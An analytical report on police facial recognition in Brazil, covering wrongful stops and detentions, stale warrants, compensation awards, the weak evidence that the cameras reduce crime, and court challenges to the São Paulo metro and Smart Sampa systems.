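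*Surveillance Algorithms*, a feature article on facial recognition in Brazil, describes a similar stop, of Gildeane Taislane Santos. Military police arrived with sirens on, took her phone, smashed her glass and drove her to a station. She had no identity document with her, so the mistake became clear only when her parents brought her ID from home. The two accounts probably describe the same woman, although the article mentions only one stop and confuses Aracaju with Copacabana. She complained to the police's internal affairs office, but neither account gives an outcome.

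The double stop in Maia's account suggests that a careful officer can't prevent repeat stops alone. After someone is cleared in the street, the wanted person's photograph stays on the watchlist and the cleared person still looks like it, so the next camera can raise the same alert. To prevent that, police would have to set the system to ignore the match, which means keeping a record of an innocent person's face. Many people would probably accept that for the length of a festival to avoid being taken away in a police van again.

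In April 2024 the facial recognition system in Aracaju's Lourival Batista stadium matched João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, with a fugitive. Five military police officers took him from the stands during the state championship final. According to The Brasilians, they searched him roughly in a separate room and made him answer several questions to prove who he was. They checked his documents only after the search, then told him that the system had confused him with someone else. The accounts do not give the length of his detention.

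Bastos complained on social media, and the public reaction led the state government to suspend police use of facial recognition. The governor expressed regret but defended the technology as a tool against crime and, Maia notes, did not acknowledge any state responsibility. The accounts mention no compensation.

It is unclear whether the suspension is still in force. Maia, writing in February 2026, mentions no end to it, and Sergipe was one of the four states that did not answer the national survey in the second half of 2024. The suspension also might not stop cities from running their own systems. CESeC's monitoring project has identified nine uses of the technology in Sergipe since 2020, mostly in Aracaju but also in smaller places such as Itabaiana and Moita Bonita. Some of these may have ended, so the count is not evidence that the state police have resumed using it.

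### Lookalikes in São Paulo and Rio

Francisco Ferreira da Silva, an 80-year-old pensioner, was a volunteer gardener at a public health clinic in São Paulo's East Zone. Smart Sampa matched him with a fugitive wanted for rape. The control room operator accepted the match, and the municipal guards who went to the clinic did not reject it. His daughter agreed that the two men looked alike, but said the fugitive was white and her father was *pardo* (mixed-race). The guards replied that they had to check his fingerprints. He spent about ten hours at a police station before he could go home, and Maia reports no compensation.

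The guards seem to have followed the city's rules, which tell them to take a person in when they cannot confirm the person's identity on the street. Under those rules, looking like someone else was enough to get an elderly man detained for most of a day. Fingerprints distinguish lookalikes well, and a portable fingerprint reader, which some police forces abroad carry, might have cleared him at the clinic.

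Silva's case probably happened in December 2024, the date Maia gives. The AFP story that the news site Citizen Digital carried in March 2026 gives only "December", which suggests 2025, but the civil liberties network INCLO had already cited the case in a 2025 report. If the 2024 date is right, the case came before São Paulo raised its alert threshold from 90 to 92 percent, and Silva may be one of the 17 mismatches that the city counted before the change.

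The best documented case in Rio is that of Natan Silva, a 24-year-old logistics assistant, reported by the investigative news agency Agência Pública and carried by Brasil de Fato. On 17 April 2024 three military police officers came into a dental clinic in Bonsucesso, in the city's North Zone, and asked him whether he was Natan. He gave them his identity card. A witness saw one of the officers draw a gun in the waiting room. Silva said the officers wondered aloud whether he was the right man, then held a gun to his back on the stairs and told him there was a warrant for his arrest.

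The officers put him in a patrol car, made several phone calls and eventually let him out. He began filming, and a friend who is a lawyer advised him from a distance. The officers then finally showed him the photograph that had led to the stop. It showed a man with a head injury and had apparently been taken inside a police station. After a tense exchange, they accepted that he was somebody else, but one of them still wanted to drive him to the station over a "discrepancy" in his taxpayer number. He refused, and later went with legal help to clear the matter up. The officers did not turn up to give evidence, and the report mentions no compensation.

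Rio's military police say that an analyst reviews the video, officers check the person in the street, and the police station confirms the identity and the warrant. In this case the analyst's review apparently let a wrong match through. The officers could have corrected it at the dentist's by comparing his face with the wanted man's photograph, but they made that comparison only after he had been in the car.

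The police also dispute that the cameras were involved. They found no record that their system had triggered a response in Bonsucesso that day, whereas Natan says an officer pointed to the camera that had identified him. The officers also had a picture, which Natan thought was about a week old, of him in a football shirt holding a motorcycle helmet. If the alert dated from then, a search of the records for 17 April would not find it, and both accounts could be true.

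It is also odd that the officers knew Natan's name, because software that had simply confused him with the injured man would have returned the injured man's name. Perhaps somebody had run Natan's picture through a database of identity documents, or perhaps the wanted man's photograph was filed under Natan's name, in which case the record was wrong as well as the match. His lawyer, Karla Romão, said there was nothing against him in the police records, which makes a mix-up in the files less likely.

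In an earlier case in Rio, in July 2019, police testing facial recognition in Copacabana took a woman to a station because the system had matched her with a woman wanted for murder, according to press reports at the time. They released her after establishing her identity. Officers had failed to catch the false match on the street, and the alert should never have been issued, because the wanted woman was already in prison and should have been removed from the watchlist.

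### The right person, but no valid reason to arrest

Guards cannot tell that a warrant is out of date by comparing faces or checking an identity card. Miguel, citing the news site Núcleo Jornalismo, describes the man whom guards handcuffed at a São Paulo health clinic and whose arrest City Hall celebrated on YouTube. The system had recognised him correctly, but his warrant had been active in the national database since 2018 although he was already serving his sentence under the open regime, which lets a convict work and live largely outside prison.

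The operator and the guards had no obvious way to notice this. The civil police could have found it in the court file, but they missed it or did not look. The man stayed in custody until his hearing the next day, when the judge noticed the error.

Miguel counts him among the 211 people police released in Smart Sampa's first year of published figures. That is probably wrong, because police released those people at stations, and he left custody only after a hearing. His case also weakens the assurance of Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, who told AFP, "No one remained imprisoned by mistake: the people were released." A judge corrected the mistake, but only after the man had spent a night in custody.

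The video added to the harm. The man was applying for a job as a driver, and people he worked with saw it. City Hall could have avoided this by waiting a day for the hearing before publishing it. A rule against showing recognisable faces of people under arrest would be safer still, since some of them will turn out to be innocent.

AFP reports that armed officers entered a mental health centre during a group therapy session and handcuffed a patient. He spent hours at the police station before the authorities established that his warrant was no longer valid and released him. The city blamed the courts for errors of this type, and AFP mentions no compensation. AFP places the case in November, while Maia mentions two errors in September 2025 through cameras inside such centres, so AFP's case may be a third incident or one of those two.

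Errors in warrant records can affect even police officers. In March 2025 Smart Sampa flagged a uniformed corporal of the state's military police in central São Paulo as a fugitive wanted for homicide. Maia attributes the alert to a possibly outdated warrant in the records of the São Paulo courts. Brasil de Fato reports that police in Rio detained a woman at New Year for a similar reason and soon released her.

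In a fourth São Paulo case, municipal guards stopped a 25-year-old woman who was 34 weeks pregnant while she was taking her two-year-old son to a medical appointment. She says the guards were so aggressive that her waters broke and she gave birth prematurely. Maia classes the stop as a facial recognition error but does not say whether the system misidentified the woman or the warrant was wrong.

These cases suggest that facial recognition may deter people from seeking medical care, a harm that counts of arrests and releases do not measure. Silva, the mental health patients and the man whose arrest went on YouTube were all at health services, and the city has more than a thousand cameras in its basic clinics. Someone who fears an old warrant or owes child support has a reason to avoid the doctor. No evidence shows how many people do so, but the city could reduce the risk by keeping facial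 recognition out of health centres, though it would miss some fugitives who go there.

### When a witness picks a photograph

Some of the worst wrongful imprisonments in Brazil begin when a victim or witness picks a suspect from police photographs. Amazonas Virtual's *Tiago Vianna Gomes, 28 anos, foi preso duas vezes* describes a man arrested twice for crimes he did not commit. He spent almost nine months in jail and could not find work afterwards. The article also covers 65 people whom the courts found innocent. Judges had ordered pre-trial detention for 54 of them, who spent an average of one year and two months in jail, with stays ranging from 24 days to six years.

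Live facial recognition played no part in these cases, although the Portuguese terms, *reconhecimento fotográfico* and *reconhecimento facial*, are easy to mix up.

A mistaken camera alert is usually easier to resolve than a mistaken photo identification, which explains the difference in the time people lost. After an alert, the dispute is usually about identity or the status of a warrant, and fingerprints or a court file can settle it in hours. A person picked from a photograph is accused of committing the crime. Proving who he is does not help him, because the witness has identified his face, and the police may have no other evidence to check her identification against.

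Software can also be involved in the second kind of case, when police search recordings. In Rio, civil police examiners compare images of crimes with faces in the state's civil identity database, which includes ordinary citizens as well as criminals. Brasil de Fato reports that a 2023 resolution lets police chiefs decide whether to send such images to the forensic institutes. The forensic expert Denise Rivera wants the rule to make examination compulsory. Her proposal seems right, because a witness who is shown a lookalike's photograph may confidently repeat the software's mistake rather than catch it.

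### Compensation and who pays

Under Article 37 of the Constitution, public bodies must compensate people for harm their agents cause, even if no agent was at fault, but claimants must prove the harm and link it to the agents' actions. *Manual da pessoa vigiada* (2024), a guide by the digital rights organisation Access Now for victims of false matches in Latin America, advises them to hand over copies of their documents and keep the originals, and to bring someone, preferably a lawyer, if they have to appear in person.

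The guide also tells people to identify themselves, ask why police are arresting them, ask bystanders to film if it is safe, and let someone know. Natan had a phone and a lawyer friend, and got a video and a police report. The woman at Pré-Caju could not have followed much of this advice after officers took her phone.

The São Paulo court found the state liable for the arrest at the health clinic and awarded the man R$5,000. According to Miguel, the judges considered the exposure on YouTube serious but gave little weight to the loss of liberty. The state attorney's office had argued that the agents were only doing their jobs by acting on a Smart Sampa alert, and blamed the national warrant database. The city also blames the courts for outdated warrants, so each body can blame another.

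Other courts have awarded more for mistaken arrests. Só Notícias' *Justiça condena Estado a indenizar homem preso por engano em Sinop* (2026) reports R$35,000 for a man who spent three days in jail in Mato Grosso in March 2023 because police confused him with a convicted killer. PB Agora's *Estado do Rio Grande do Norte é condenado a pagar* (2026) reports R$50,000 for a man arrested in February 2026 because the authorities confused him with a convicted robber. Neither report mentions facial recognition, so the cases are useful only for comparing amounts.

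Differences between judges and in the length of custody may explain part of the gap. The São Paulo man was also the person named in the warrant and was serving a sentence, so the judges may have thought he suffered less than an innocent man mistaken for a killer. But there was no more reason to jail him that night than to jail the other two.

An award of R$5,000 gives the authorities little reason to be more careful. Police released 211 people at stations in Smart Sampa's first year of figures. If all of them had sued and won that much, the awards would have totalled about R$1.06 million, roughly three days of the programme's running costs. Few people will sue for that sum, especially if the case takes years. The man in Mato Grosso waited more than three and a half years for his judgment, though the one in Rio Grande do Norte waited about ten months.

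### Why most mistakes stay unknown

Individual cases are good evidence of how mistakes happen, because they show what the officers saw, what they ignored and what finally changed their minds, but they are poor evidence of how often. CESeC found 24 reported failures nationwide between 2019 and April 2025. But police records for central Rio alone list 106 stops of the wrong person in 2024, and São Paulo's first transparency report lists 82 people released at stations in six months. Together, those two sets of records contain nearly eight times as many mistakes as the national list.

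One reason is that the person stopped may never learn that a camera was responsible. Natan found out because he asked and an officer told him. Someone released after a quick identity check may think it was an ordinary stop, and has little to gain from complaining. Those who do complain may find, as Natan did, that the police have no record of an alert. Brasil de Fato mentions a Black psychologist, also misidentified as a criminal in Rio, who took her case to the state assembly's human rights commission, which many people would not know how to do.

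The cases reported in the press are also not typical. Journalists are more likely to write about an 80-year-old gardener, a pregnant woman or a young man who posts about his ordeal than about a debtor whose child support warrant had lapsed. People with a past conviction have reasons to avoid publicity, and child support cases are confidential. Misidentifications therefore dominate the well-known stories, although in São Paulo more than twice as many people were taken to police stations because of outdated warrants. A reader who knew only the news stories would probably conclude that better software was the main remedy.

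## What the cameras have done for arrests and crime

Facial recognition has helped Brazilian police find thousands of people with arrest warrants, some of them wanted for murder or rape. In São Paulo, about half of those arrested probably owed child support. City Hall also credits its cameras with a fall in robberies, but a fall in one city over one year is not enough to establish the cause. Researchers could test whether the cameras reduced robberies by using methods from studies of other police tactics in Brazil.

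### The supporters' case

By October 2026, São Paulo's city government was crediting Smart Sampa with the capture of 3,629 fugitives and with helping police make 6,850 arrests of people caught committing crimes. The programme located 102 missing people in the first year of published figures. São Paulo has about 6 percent of Brazil's population but had nearly one in five of its mobile phone robberies in 2024. The city government told AFP that robberies fell by nearly 15 percent in 2025.

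Individual arrests can be impressive too. ABCD Jornal's *Smart Sampa alcança a marca de 1.000 foragidos da Justiça capturados* describes the programme's thousandth capture, in April 2025. A camera identified a 70-year-old man as he entered a public health clinic. He had been on the run since March 2019 and had a 32-year sentence for raping a child or another person unable to consent. Without facial recognition, he might have stayed free for years.

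Supporters can also argue that the arrests are relatively calm, because officers know whom they are looking for and why. Correio da Manhã's *Smart Sampa auxiliou em 4 mil prisões em flagrante em São Paulo* (2026) reports that guards made all the detentions without using firearms.

ABCD Jornal cites a poll by the Ipespe institute in which 89 percent of residents approved of the programme. A city leaflet from August 2025, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Maior sistema de câmeras inteligentes da América Latina* (2025), cited another approval poll, by Real Time Big Data. The Ipespe poll came out before the city had published any figures on people whom guards detained by mistake. Approval might well remain high despite those figures, but it doesn't show whether the programme makes residents safer.

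### Face matches and arrests in the act

The two main totals, fugitives and arrests in the act, measure different things. The 3,629 fugitives are people the software matched with a photograph on the watchlist. An arrest in the act requires neither a warrant nor a match. A guard watching ordinary video can spot a robbery and send a patrol without knowing who the robber is. Correio da Manhã lists drug dealing, robbery, theft, assault and vandalism among the arrests in the act.

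Arrests in the act make up 65 percent of the combined total, and the city could probably still make most of them without face matching. It is also unclear how much the cameras contributed to each arrest. City Hall says Smart Sampa "helped", which could mean that an operator saw the crime first or that a camera confirmed what officers on the spot already knew.

The programme's work on domestic violence does not depend on face matching either. Between May and November 2025, guards answered 358 calls under a scheme for women with court protection orders, who can use an app linked to the control room. Good results from this scheme support the use of the control room and the app, not face matching.

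Since late 2025, face matches have led to fewer arrests a month, while arrests in the act have become more frequent. Smart Sampa's face matches led to about 200 arrests a month between May and November 2025. If City Hall's October 2026 total counts the same kind of arrest, they led to fewer than 120 a month over the next 11 months, although the network kept growing. Arrests in the act averaged at most about 150 a month between August 2025 and late March 2026, when the total reached 4,010. From then until October, they averaged more than 400 a month.

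One plausible reason for the slowdown is that the cameras had already found the easiest fugitives, and new warrants add others more slowly. The city may also have tightened its checks, which would be a good reason for the slowdown.

Bahia's results also suggest that the number of cameras matters less than where they are and how quickly officers respond. The state has about 1,200 facial recognition cameras in 81 municipalities, according to Bahia Notícias' *Reconhecimento facial localiza 870 devedores de pensão alimentícia na Bahia em 2026* (2026). The system led to 2,060 arrests in 2025 and passed that total in early November 2026, according to Jornal da Mídia's *Reconhecimento facial da Bahia supera em novembro total de prisões de 2025* (2026). São Paulo's face matches led to 2,351 arrests in a comparable year, and its August 2025 leaflet advertised 32,000 cameras with facial identification.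 Even if only a fraction of those were scanning faces, Bahia made far more arrests per camera. Many of Bahia's cameras cover festivals and football matches, where crowds are large and police are already present.

### What the warrants were for

Many of the 3,629 people City Hall says Smart Sampa "sent" back to prison were neither convicts nor suspects, though ABCD Jornal called the first thousand "criminals". City Hall's second transparency report breaks down the 1,198 arrests made between May and November 2025 by the grounds for the warrant.

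| Ground of the warrant | People arrested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 113 | 9.4% |
| Drug trafficking | 98 | 8.2% |
| Theft | 90 | 7.5% |
| Bodily injury | 44 | 3.7% |
| Homicide | 38 | 3.2% |
| Rape | 28 | 2.3% |
| Robbery resulting in death | 20 | 1.7% |
| Remaining named offences | 127 | 10.6% |
| No offence recorded | 45 | 3.8% |
| "Other" | 595 | 49.7% |

In the first six months, 540 of 1,153 people, or 47 percent, were in the "other" category. According to a critical report by lawyers cited in the AFP story, nearly all of them owed child support.

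The city's figures make that plausible. The city counts child support under "other" in its table of arrests but lists it separately in its table of stale warrants. Of the 88 people whom guards took in on stale warrants in the same period, 44 were child support cases, and the other 44 all fell under a named crime. Child support orders lapse more often than other warrants, so the second table probably overstates their share of arrests. But the city clearly has the number of child support arrests and could publish it.

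Some police forces publish the reasons for facial recognition arrests. According to Ferreira and colleagues, 148 of the 248 people arrested through the technology in central Rio in 2024 (60 percent) owed child support. Another 42 were wanted for robbery and 13 for homicide or femicide. In Bahia, child support accounted for 870 of 1,847 arrests (47 percent) between January and mid-September 2026, up from 26 percent between 2019 and the end of 2025. Child support cases therefore account for much of the state's recent growth in arrests.

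Brazilian judges jail parents who owe child support to make them pay, not to punish them. Colonel André Borges, who runs the Bahia security department's telecommunications, says facial recognition helps enforce court decisions and protect the rights of children who depend on the money. His argument is serious, because a parent who avoids paying can leave a child without food. Amarilis Costa, a co-author of the lawyers' report, replies that a programme sold as a solution to crime is being used for "civil control".

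Enforcing child support may be a good use of the cameras, but it is not crime control, and the two need different measures. For child support, the useful measure is how much more likely arrested debtors were to pay than similar debtors whom no camera found. Neither São Paulo's reports nor Bahia's arrest figures include it. Trícia Calmon, an official in Bahia's human rights department, says that debtors can also spend another day or two in jail after they pay.

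### Three hundred times better?

The best-known Brazilian comparison of facial recognition with ordinary policing is the Rio officers' study. Ferreira and colleagues compared two groups of police stops in the city centre in 2024. After facial recognition alerts, officers stopped 501 people and arrested 248 on warrants, about one in two. In the same area, a patrol programme called Segurança Presente stopped 53,218 people and recorded 86 warrants served, about one for every 619 people stopped. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that facial recognition is 309 times as effective at catching fugitives.

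The arithmetic is roughly right, but the comparison favors the software. Officers who respond to an alert stop someone because software has matched them with a warrant. Officers on patrol stop people for many reasons, including suspected drugs or weapons, and most of those stops weren't attempts to find a fugitive. The study also leaves out the 753 alerts after which police found nobody. With those included, 19 percent of alerts led to an arrest, still more than 100 times the patrols' rate.

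The comparison does establish that, for serving warrants, an alert is a much better reason to stop someone than an officer's hunch. This matters in Brazil, where police stop huge numbers of people who turn out to have no warrant. But the study contains no evidence that Rio's patrols stopped fewer people once the cameras arrived.

The study's annual warrant figures are more useful for judging how many arrests were extra. Police in central Rio served 699 warrants in 2024, the most since the series began in 2012, but only 96 more than the pre-pandemic average of 603 a year between 2016 and 2019. Facial recognition accounted for 248 of the 699. Ordinary policing may have weakened and the cameras made up for it, or police might have made some of the 248 arrests anyway. The real gain is probably between about 100 and 248 arrests, though Ferreira and colleagues say one year is too short to judge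 the effect.

The researchers also found that officers had little incentive to chase alerts. Rio's police earn bonuses for meeting targets for reducing killings and robberies, and serving warrants does not count towards them. Some alerts came from cameras beside transport hubs, where the person could leave before a patrol arrived. An officer who runs one of the local units told the researchers that intermediaries delayed the alerts.

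Ferreira and colleagues expect arrests to help reduce crime but write that they cannot affirm this. The data don't show where the arrested people had committed their offences, so arresting a robber in central Rio may prevent robberies in another part of the state or may not prevent any.

### Why a fall in robberies proves little

São Paulo's 15 percent fall is from one year to the next. Rebello (2026), in *O que Luziânia tem a ensinar ao Brasil para enfrentar o crime*, reports a similar claim from Luziânia, in Goiás, that crime fell and police solved twice as many cases within months of the city installing smart cameras. Smart cameras do not necessarily recognise faces, and one city's figures over a few months can change for many reasons.

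The first problem is that robberies may already have been falling before the cameras were installed. If they had been falling by 10 percent a year, anything new in 2025 could explain at most 5 points of a 15 percent fall. Cities also tend to buy technology after a bad year, and a bad year is often followed by a better one whatever the government does.

Other policing changed at the same time. Marginal Revolution's *Why crime will decline in (most of) Brazil* (2026), an economics blog post favourable to Smart Sampa, notes that Brazilian police are also investing in body-worn cameras and networks of microphones. Patrols can have a much bigger effect than 15 percent. Mancha, Weintraub and Monteiro (2026) studied RAIO, a selective rapid-response squad in the northeastern state of Ceará. Because the squad reached different places at different times, they could compare changes in crime in places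 with and without it. They estimate that it cut robberies by 84 percent and homicides by 57 percent.

Arrests in Ceará fell along with crime. Mancha and colleagues take this as a sign that the squad worked mainly by deterring crime. An arrest counter like São Paulo's *prisômetro* would have made the squad look like a failure.

Robbers may also respond to cameras by moving to the next neighbourhood or town, or by switching to another offence. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) examined short, highly visible police crackdowns in Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. It compared small areas at the same time of day and on the same day of the week, and checked whether crime shifted to nearby places or later hours. Violent crime fell by 35 percent, with little sign of such shifts. Fixed cameras may work differently, because robbers can learn where they are. If crime falls across a whole city,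 it can't simply have moved between neighbourhoods, but it may have moved to surrounding municipalities.

Arrests through face matching are also unlikely to explain much of São Paulo's fall in robberies. The city has about 100,000 robberies a year, so a 15 percent drop is about 15,000 robberies. At the mid-2025 rate, facial recognition leads to about 230 arrests a year on robbery warrants. To account for the whole drop, each person arrested would otherwise have had to commit about 65 robberies that year. Some robbers may be that active, but the average one almost certainly isn't, and a few of those arrested had probably given up crime.

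Live facial recognition mostly threatens people who already have a warrant, which weakens any argument that it also deters crime. A robber without a warrant has more to fear from ordinary video, or from police searching recordings afterwards. If cameras did reduce robberies in 2025, ordinary video may account for most of the reduction.

### What would settle the question

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures the effect of live facial recognition on crime in Salvador, Rio or São Paulo against a comparison group, though one may exist. São Paulo's transparency reports count stops, arrests and releases but don't include crime rates.

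*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an economics paper from the University of Virginia, uses bans on police facial recognition in Massachusetts to study the technology's effect on crime. Sergipe's suspension of facial recognition in 2024 could allow a similar study in Brazil, although one small state would give a weak test.

A planned trial would separate the effect of the face-matching software from the effect of the cameras, which comparing yearly totals cannot do. Where central computers do the matching, a city could choose by lottery which areas have it switched on and leave ordinary video running everywhere. Researchers would then compare robberies in areas with and without face matching, and in the streets around them. Surveys of victims would help too, since many people never report a stolen phone.

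The Rio study points to a weakness in such a trial. If cameras in the centre catch a man who used to rob people in the East Zone, the benefit appears there rather than near the cameras. A second trial could avoid this by varying the watchlist instead. When São Paulo's list more than doubled in 2025, the authorities could have added the new names in random order over several months. Comparing people added early with people added late would show how many of them police would have caught anyway, and how many reoffended while still free. Because leaving a dangerous fugitive off the list for research would be hard to defend, people wanted for murder or rape would be added at once, and only the others in random order.

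No federal law requires any of this, and neither did the conditions for federal security grants in 2019. São Paulo's early terms of reference did not link the supplier's pay to crime figures. The city plans to reach 100,000 cameras by 2028, according to Marginal Revolution. If it chose by lottery which neighbourhoods got the new cameras first, it could run the trial as part of this expansion.

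## Courts, prosecutors, auditors and the data protection authority

Judges in São Paulo have twice blocked a public facial recognition system before it began operating, and appeal judges lifted both orders. Courts are known to have stopped only one system already in use, which a private company ran to study metro passengers' reactions to advertisements. Prosecutors, public defenders and the ANPD have demanded documents, issued recommendations and gone to court, but none of them has yet stopped a police system.

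### Advertising cameras on the Yellow Line

ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, put cameras on advertising panels in its stations, with software that detected passengers' faces and read their reactions and emotions. Idec, a consumer rights group, sued in 2018 and asked the state court, the Tribunal de Justiça (TJSP), to ban the collection of images and biometric data without passengers' consent. TJSP's judgment covers seven stations.

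Early in the case a judge granted Idec an urgent order. According to TJSP (2021), the judge later required ViaQuatro to put stickers on the cameras to guarantee that it complied. This was sensible, because passengers can see that a lens is covered but can't see whether software is running.

The main question, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022), was whether Brazilian law allowed the technology without passengers' consent. In May 2021 Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição partly upheld Idec's claim, relying on the consumer protection code and the LGPD's rules for sensitive data. She ordered ViaQuatro to stop capturing the images and awarded R$100,000 in collective damages. Idec, the public defenders and the prosecutors all appealed for more. Idec (2023) reported that on 10 May 2023 the appeal judges raised the damages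 to R$500,000, payable to a public fund. ViaQuatro could still appeal.

The case is a weak precedent against the police, who do not need passengers' consent and mostly fall outside the LGPD. It is more useful on harm, because the judges did not require proof that the software had misidentified a passenger or cost anyone money. They accepted that scanning the faces of a crowd can wrong everyone in it.

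### The metro's own cameras

The state-owned company that runs Lines 1, 2 and 3 signed a R$58.6 million contract in 2019 for a new surveillance system. The system was to have about 5,000 cameras, some 600 of them with facial recognition software, according to Mendonça (2024), who studied the court file for a thesis at the University of Brasília.

In 2020 the state and federal public defenders, Idec, and two free-expression groups, Intervozes and Artigo 19, asked a court to make the metro produce its documents, including any impact assessment, evidence of accuracy and plans to share data. The court agreed, and the metro handed over the documents behind the tender. In March 2022 the same organisations sued to stop the facial recognition and claimed R$42.8 million in collective damages, the value of the contract after taxes.

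They argued that the metro would capture every passenger's biometric data without consent, had not disclosed which photographs were used to train the software, and had no plan for a data leak. They also argued that errors would affect Black passengers most.

The metro replied that the system was meant mainly for running the stations and that identifying people was a minor function, according to the summary of its case in TJSP's appeal order of April 2022. It said computers would help staff notice a person on the tracks, a forgotten bag or a crowd that called for more trains. Staff would identify faces only in specific cases, such as a search for a missing person or for someone who had committed a crime in a station. New images would overwrite old ones after 30 days.

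The metro also claimed the LGPD's public security exclusion, citing a 1974 law that makes whoever runs a metro responsible for its security. But the exclusion covers only processing done exclusively for public security, and the metro told the court that its processing would be linked to security "most of the time". A system that also helps decide when to add trains seems to fall outside the exclusion, at least for that use. The 1974 law would presumably cover ViaQuatro too, so a private company could claim the exclusion by using its cameras for security instead of advertising. Mendonça objects that the Constitution's list of public security bodies does not include metro companies, and that even the police have no specific law allowing them to process biometric data.

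As evidence of accuracy, the supplier offered a NIST test on passport photographs, with false positives of about 0.1 percent and false negatives of 0.91 percent. The metro carries about 4 million passengers a day. If 0.1 percent were the chance of a false alert per passenger, the system would produce 4,000 a day. If it were the chance per comparison, as is usual in such tests, a watchlist of only 1,000 faces would falsely flag more than six passengers in ten. The metro would have had to set a much stricter threshold for a match, so the supplier's figures were of little use for predicting how the system would perform in the stations. The company promised further tests after installation.

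In an order of 22 March (TJSP, 2022), Judge Cynthia Thomé barred the metro from processing passengers' biometric data for facial recognition but let it install the equipment. She found that neither the tender documents nor the contract set out the criteria, conditions or purposes of the facial recognition. The metro's plan to use the system on behalf of other public bodies was still conjecture, which she took as a sign that the project was insecure. She allowed installation because the contract was in force, the metro had invested heavily and a halt could cause irreversible losses.

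Her compromise protected passengers for the time being, but it let the metro finish building the system. After that, only a court order would keep it off. Outsiders would also have struggled to check whether the metro obeyed, since nobody had to cover these lenses.

The metro appealed, arguing that its opponents could not claim urgency after waiting almost two years to sue over a system that was not yet running. In April Judge Maria Laura Tavares left the ban in place until the full appeal. She reasoned that the ban did the metro no harm because the system was not running.

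Her chamber overturned the ban on 10 October 2022. Three weeks later, Eduardo Suplicy, who was chairing the city council's hearing on Smart Sampa, praised the ban as a model for Smart Sampa, apparently unaware that it had been overturned. Councillor Daniel Annenberg then said the judges had found that the LGPD allows facial recognition cameras exclusively for public security, according to the Câmara Municipal de São Paulo transcript.

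If Annenberg's summary is right, the reasoning is doubtful, because an exclusion from one statute does not authorise anything. The appeal judges may have relied on the 1974 law for authority instead, but that law gives the metro a duty without mentioning biometric data.

The reversal applied only to the interim ban, so the suit continued. In 2024 the parties were still waiting for the technical examination by a court expert that they had requested.

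### The Smart Sampa tender

In December 2022, São Paulo suspended its first auction to buy Smart Sampa without a judge ordering it to. The city said it wanted to remove "any and all doubt" about the programme, according to the law firm BMA. Weeks earlier, a coalition of civil society groups had published a statement against the programme under the slogan "Take my face out of your sights".

The municipal audit court, which checks the city's spending, also examined the tender notice. Its findings may have contributed to the suspension, but the city presented the decision as its own. According to J1 Diário, the people who later sued complained that the audit court's report showed little concern about racial discrimination. Auditors mostly check whether a purchase is lawful and good value, but even that gave them reason to ask why the city specified the error rate so much more loosely than the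 number of cameras.

Councillor Silvia Ferraro, of the left-wing party PSOL, and others challenged the second attempt in court with an *ação popular*, a suit that any voter can file against an unlawful act by public authorities. They argued that the system would discriminate by race and gender. On 18 May 2023, five days before the auction was due, Judge Luis Manuel Fonseca Pires suspended the auction without waiting for the city's defence.

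In his decision (TJSP, 2023), Fonseca Pires accepted that the technology could speed up police work and said there was no definitive obstacle to using it. But he wrote that the city first needed precise legal rules, because it could not know which product to buy until a law had settled how the system was allowed to process data. He cited four bills in Congress and one in the city council as evidence that legislators also saw a need for rules.

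His most original argument was that a match by a government camera leaves the person it picks out to prove their innocence. The match carries extra weight because Brazilian administrative law presumes that official acts are valid and people tend to think of computers as neutral. Later stops in Aracaju and Rio support this. Officers treated the alert as true until the person produced a document or an argument that persuaded them otherwise.

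His evidence of discrimination was weaker. He relied on the finding that 90 percent of people arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black, which counts arrests, not errors. He also cited the American actor Michael B. Jordan, whom police in Ceará had included among the suspects in a massacre. Officers had put the actor's picture in a set of photographs for identification, and no camera had matched his face.

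The city appealed, and within days the appeal judges let the auction go ahead. Paola Lorena, the judge in charge of the appeal, found "no substantiated evidence" that video surveillance would worsen social and racial discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *São Paulo to proceed with citywide facial recognition program*. The city rescheduled the auction for 26 May, according to Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023).

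Lorena's reason answers the argument for which Fonseca Pires had the weakest evidence, but not his argument that the law must come first, which would hold even if the software made no mistakes. Lorena also wanted evidence that the plaintiffs could hardly have supplied, since São Paulo had no system to test and the tender did not require bidders to measure errors by race.

No court appears to have ruled on the programme as a whole since then. In the only known ruling against its use, a court awarded R$5,000 to the man whom guards arrested at a health clinic.

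### Rulings on mistaken identification

Brazilian courts have a separate body of rulings on mistaken identification by witnesses. Mendonça searched the databases of the Federal Supreme Court, the Superior Court of Justice, the federal courts and all 27 state-level courts for the term *reconhecimento facial*. The results were either cases in which judges used the term loosely to mean recognition from photographs, or unrelated disputes, such as whether a contract signed with a face scan was valid.

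Article 226 of the Code of Criminal Procedure sets the basic rule for how witnesses identify suspects. The witness first describes the person. Police then place the suspect beside others who look similar, if possible, and record the result in writing. These steps guard against weak memory and suggestion.

Rules on line-ups protect a witness's memory, but an alert from a street camera involves no witness. Those rules would not have helped the gardener in São Paulo or the woman at the Aracaju festival.

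The rules on identification by witnesses in Article 226 of the Code of Criminal Procedure could matter when police search recordings. If software suggests a face and an investigator shows it to the victim, Article 226 applies to the victim's choice. But it has no requirements for the search that produced the face, so a court could approve a properly conducted line-up without learning that the suspect was included only because software had ranked him highly. A duty to disclose the search, the score and the other candidates to the defence would be a useful addition.

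An alert record might also be used as evidence that someone was at a certain place at a certain time. Judges would then have to decide how far to trust it under the ordinary rules of evidence. An obvious defence would be to cite the security flaw that might have let outsiders insert false sightings into Smart Sampa.

Mendonça's search also found no Supreme Court ruling on police facial recognition, and there seems to have been none since. The Court's most closely related decisions concern data sharing between public bodies and the patrol powers of municipal guards.

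### Defenders and prosecutors

Brazil's public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer and can also sue on behalf of groups, as they did against the metro. Outside court, they can only make recommendations. Before the 2025 Carnival, São Paulo's defenders recommended suspending facial recognition during the festivities. In a draft motion, state legislators accused the defenders of neglecting public safety at an event where large crowds raise the risk of crime, and argued that security is also a fundamental right (Assembleia Legislativa do Estado de São Paulo, 2025).

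Prosecutors can open a civil inquiry, demand documents and ask a judge to stop an unlawful practice. Their record on facial recognition is mixed. They supported higher damages against ViaQuatro, and in October 2026 they began looking into the Smart Sampa leak.

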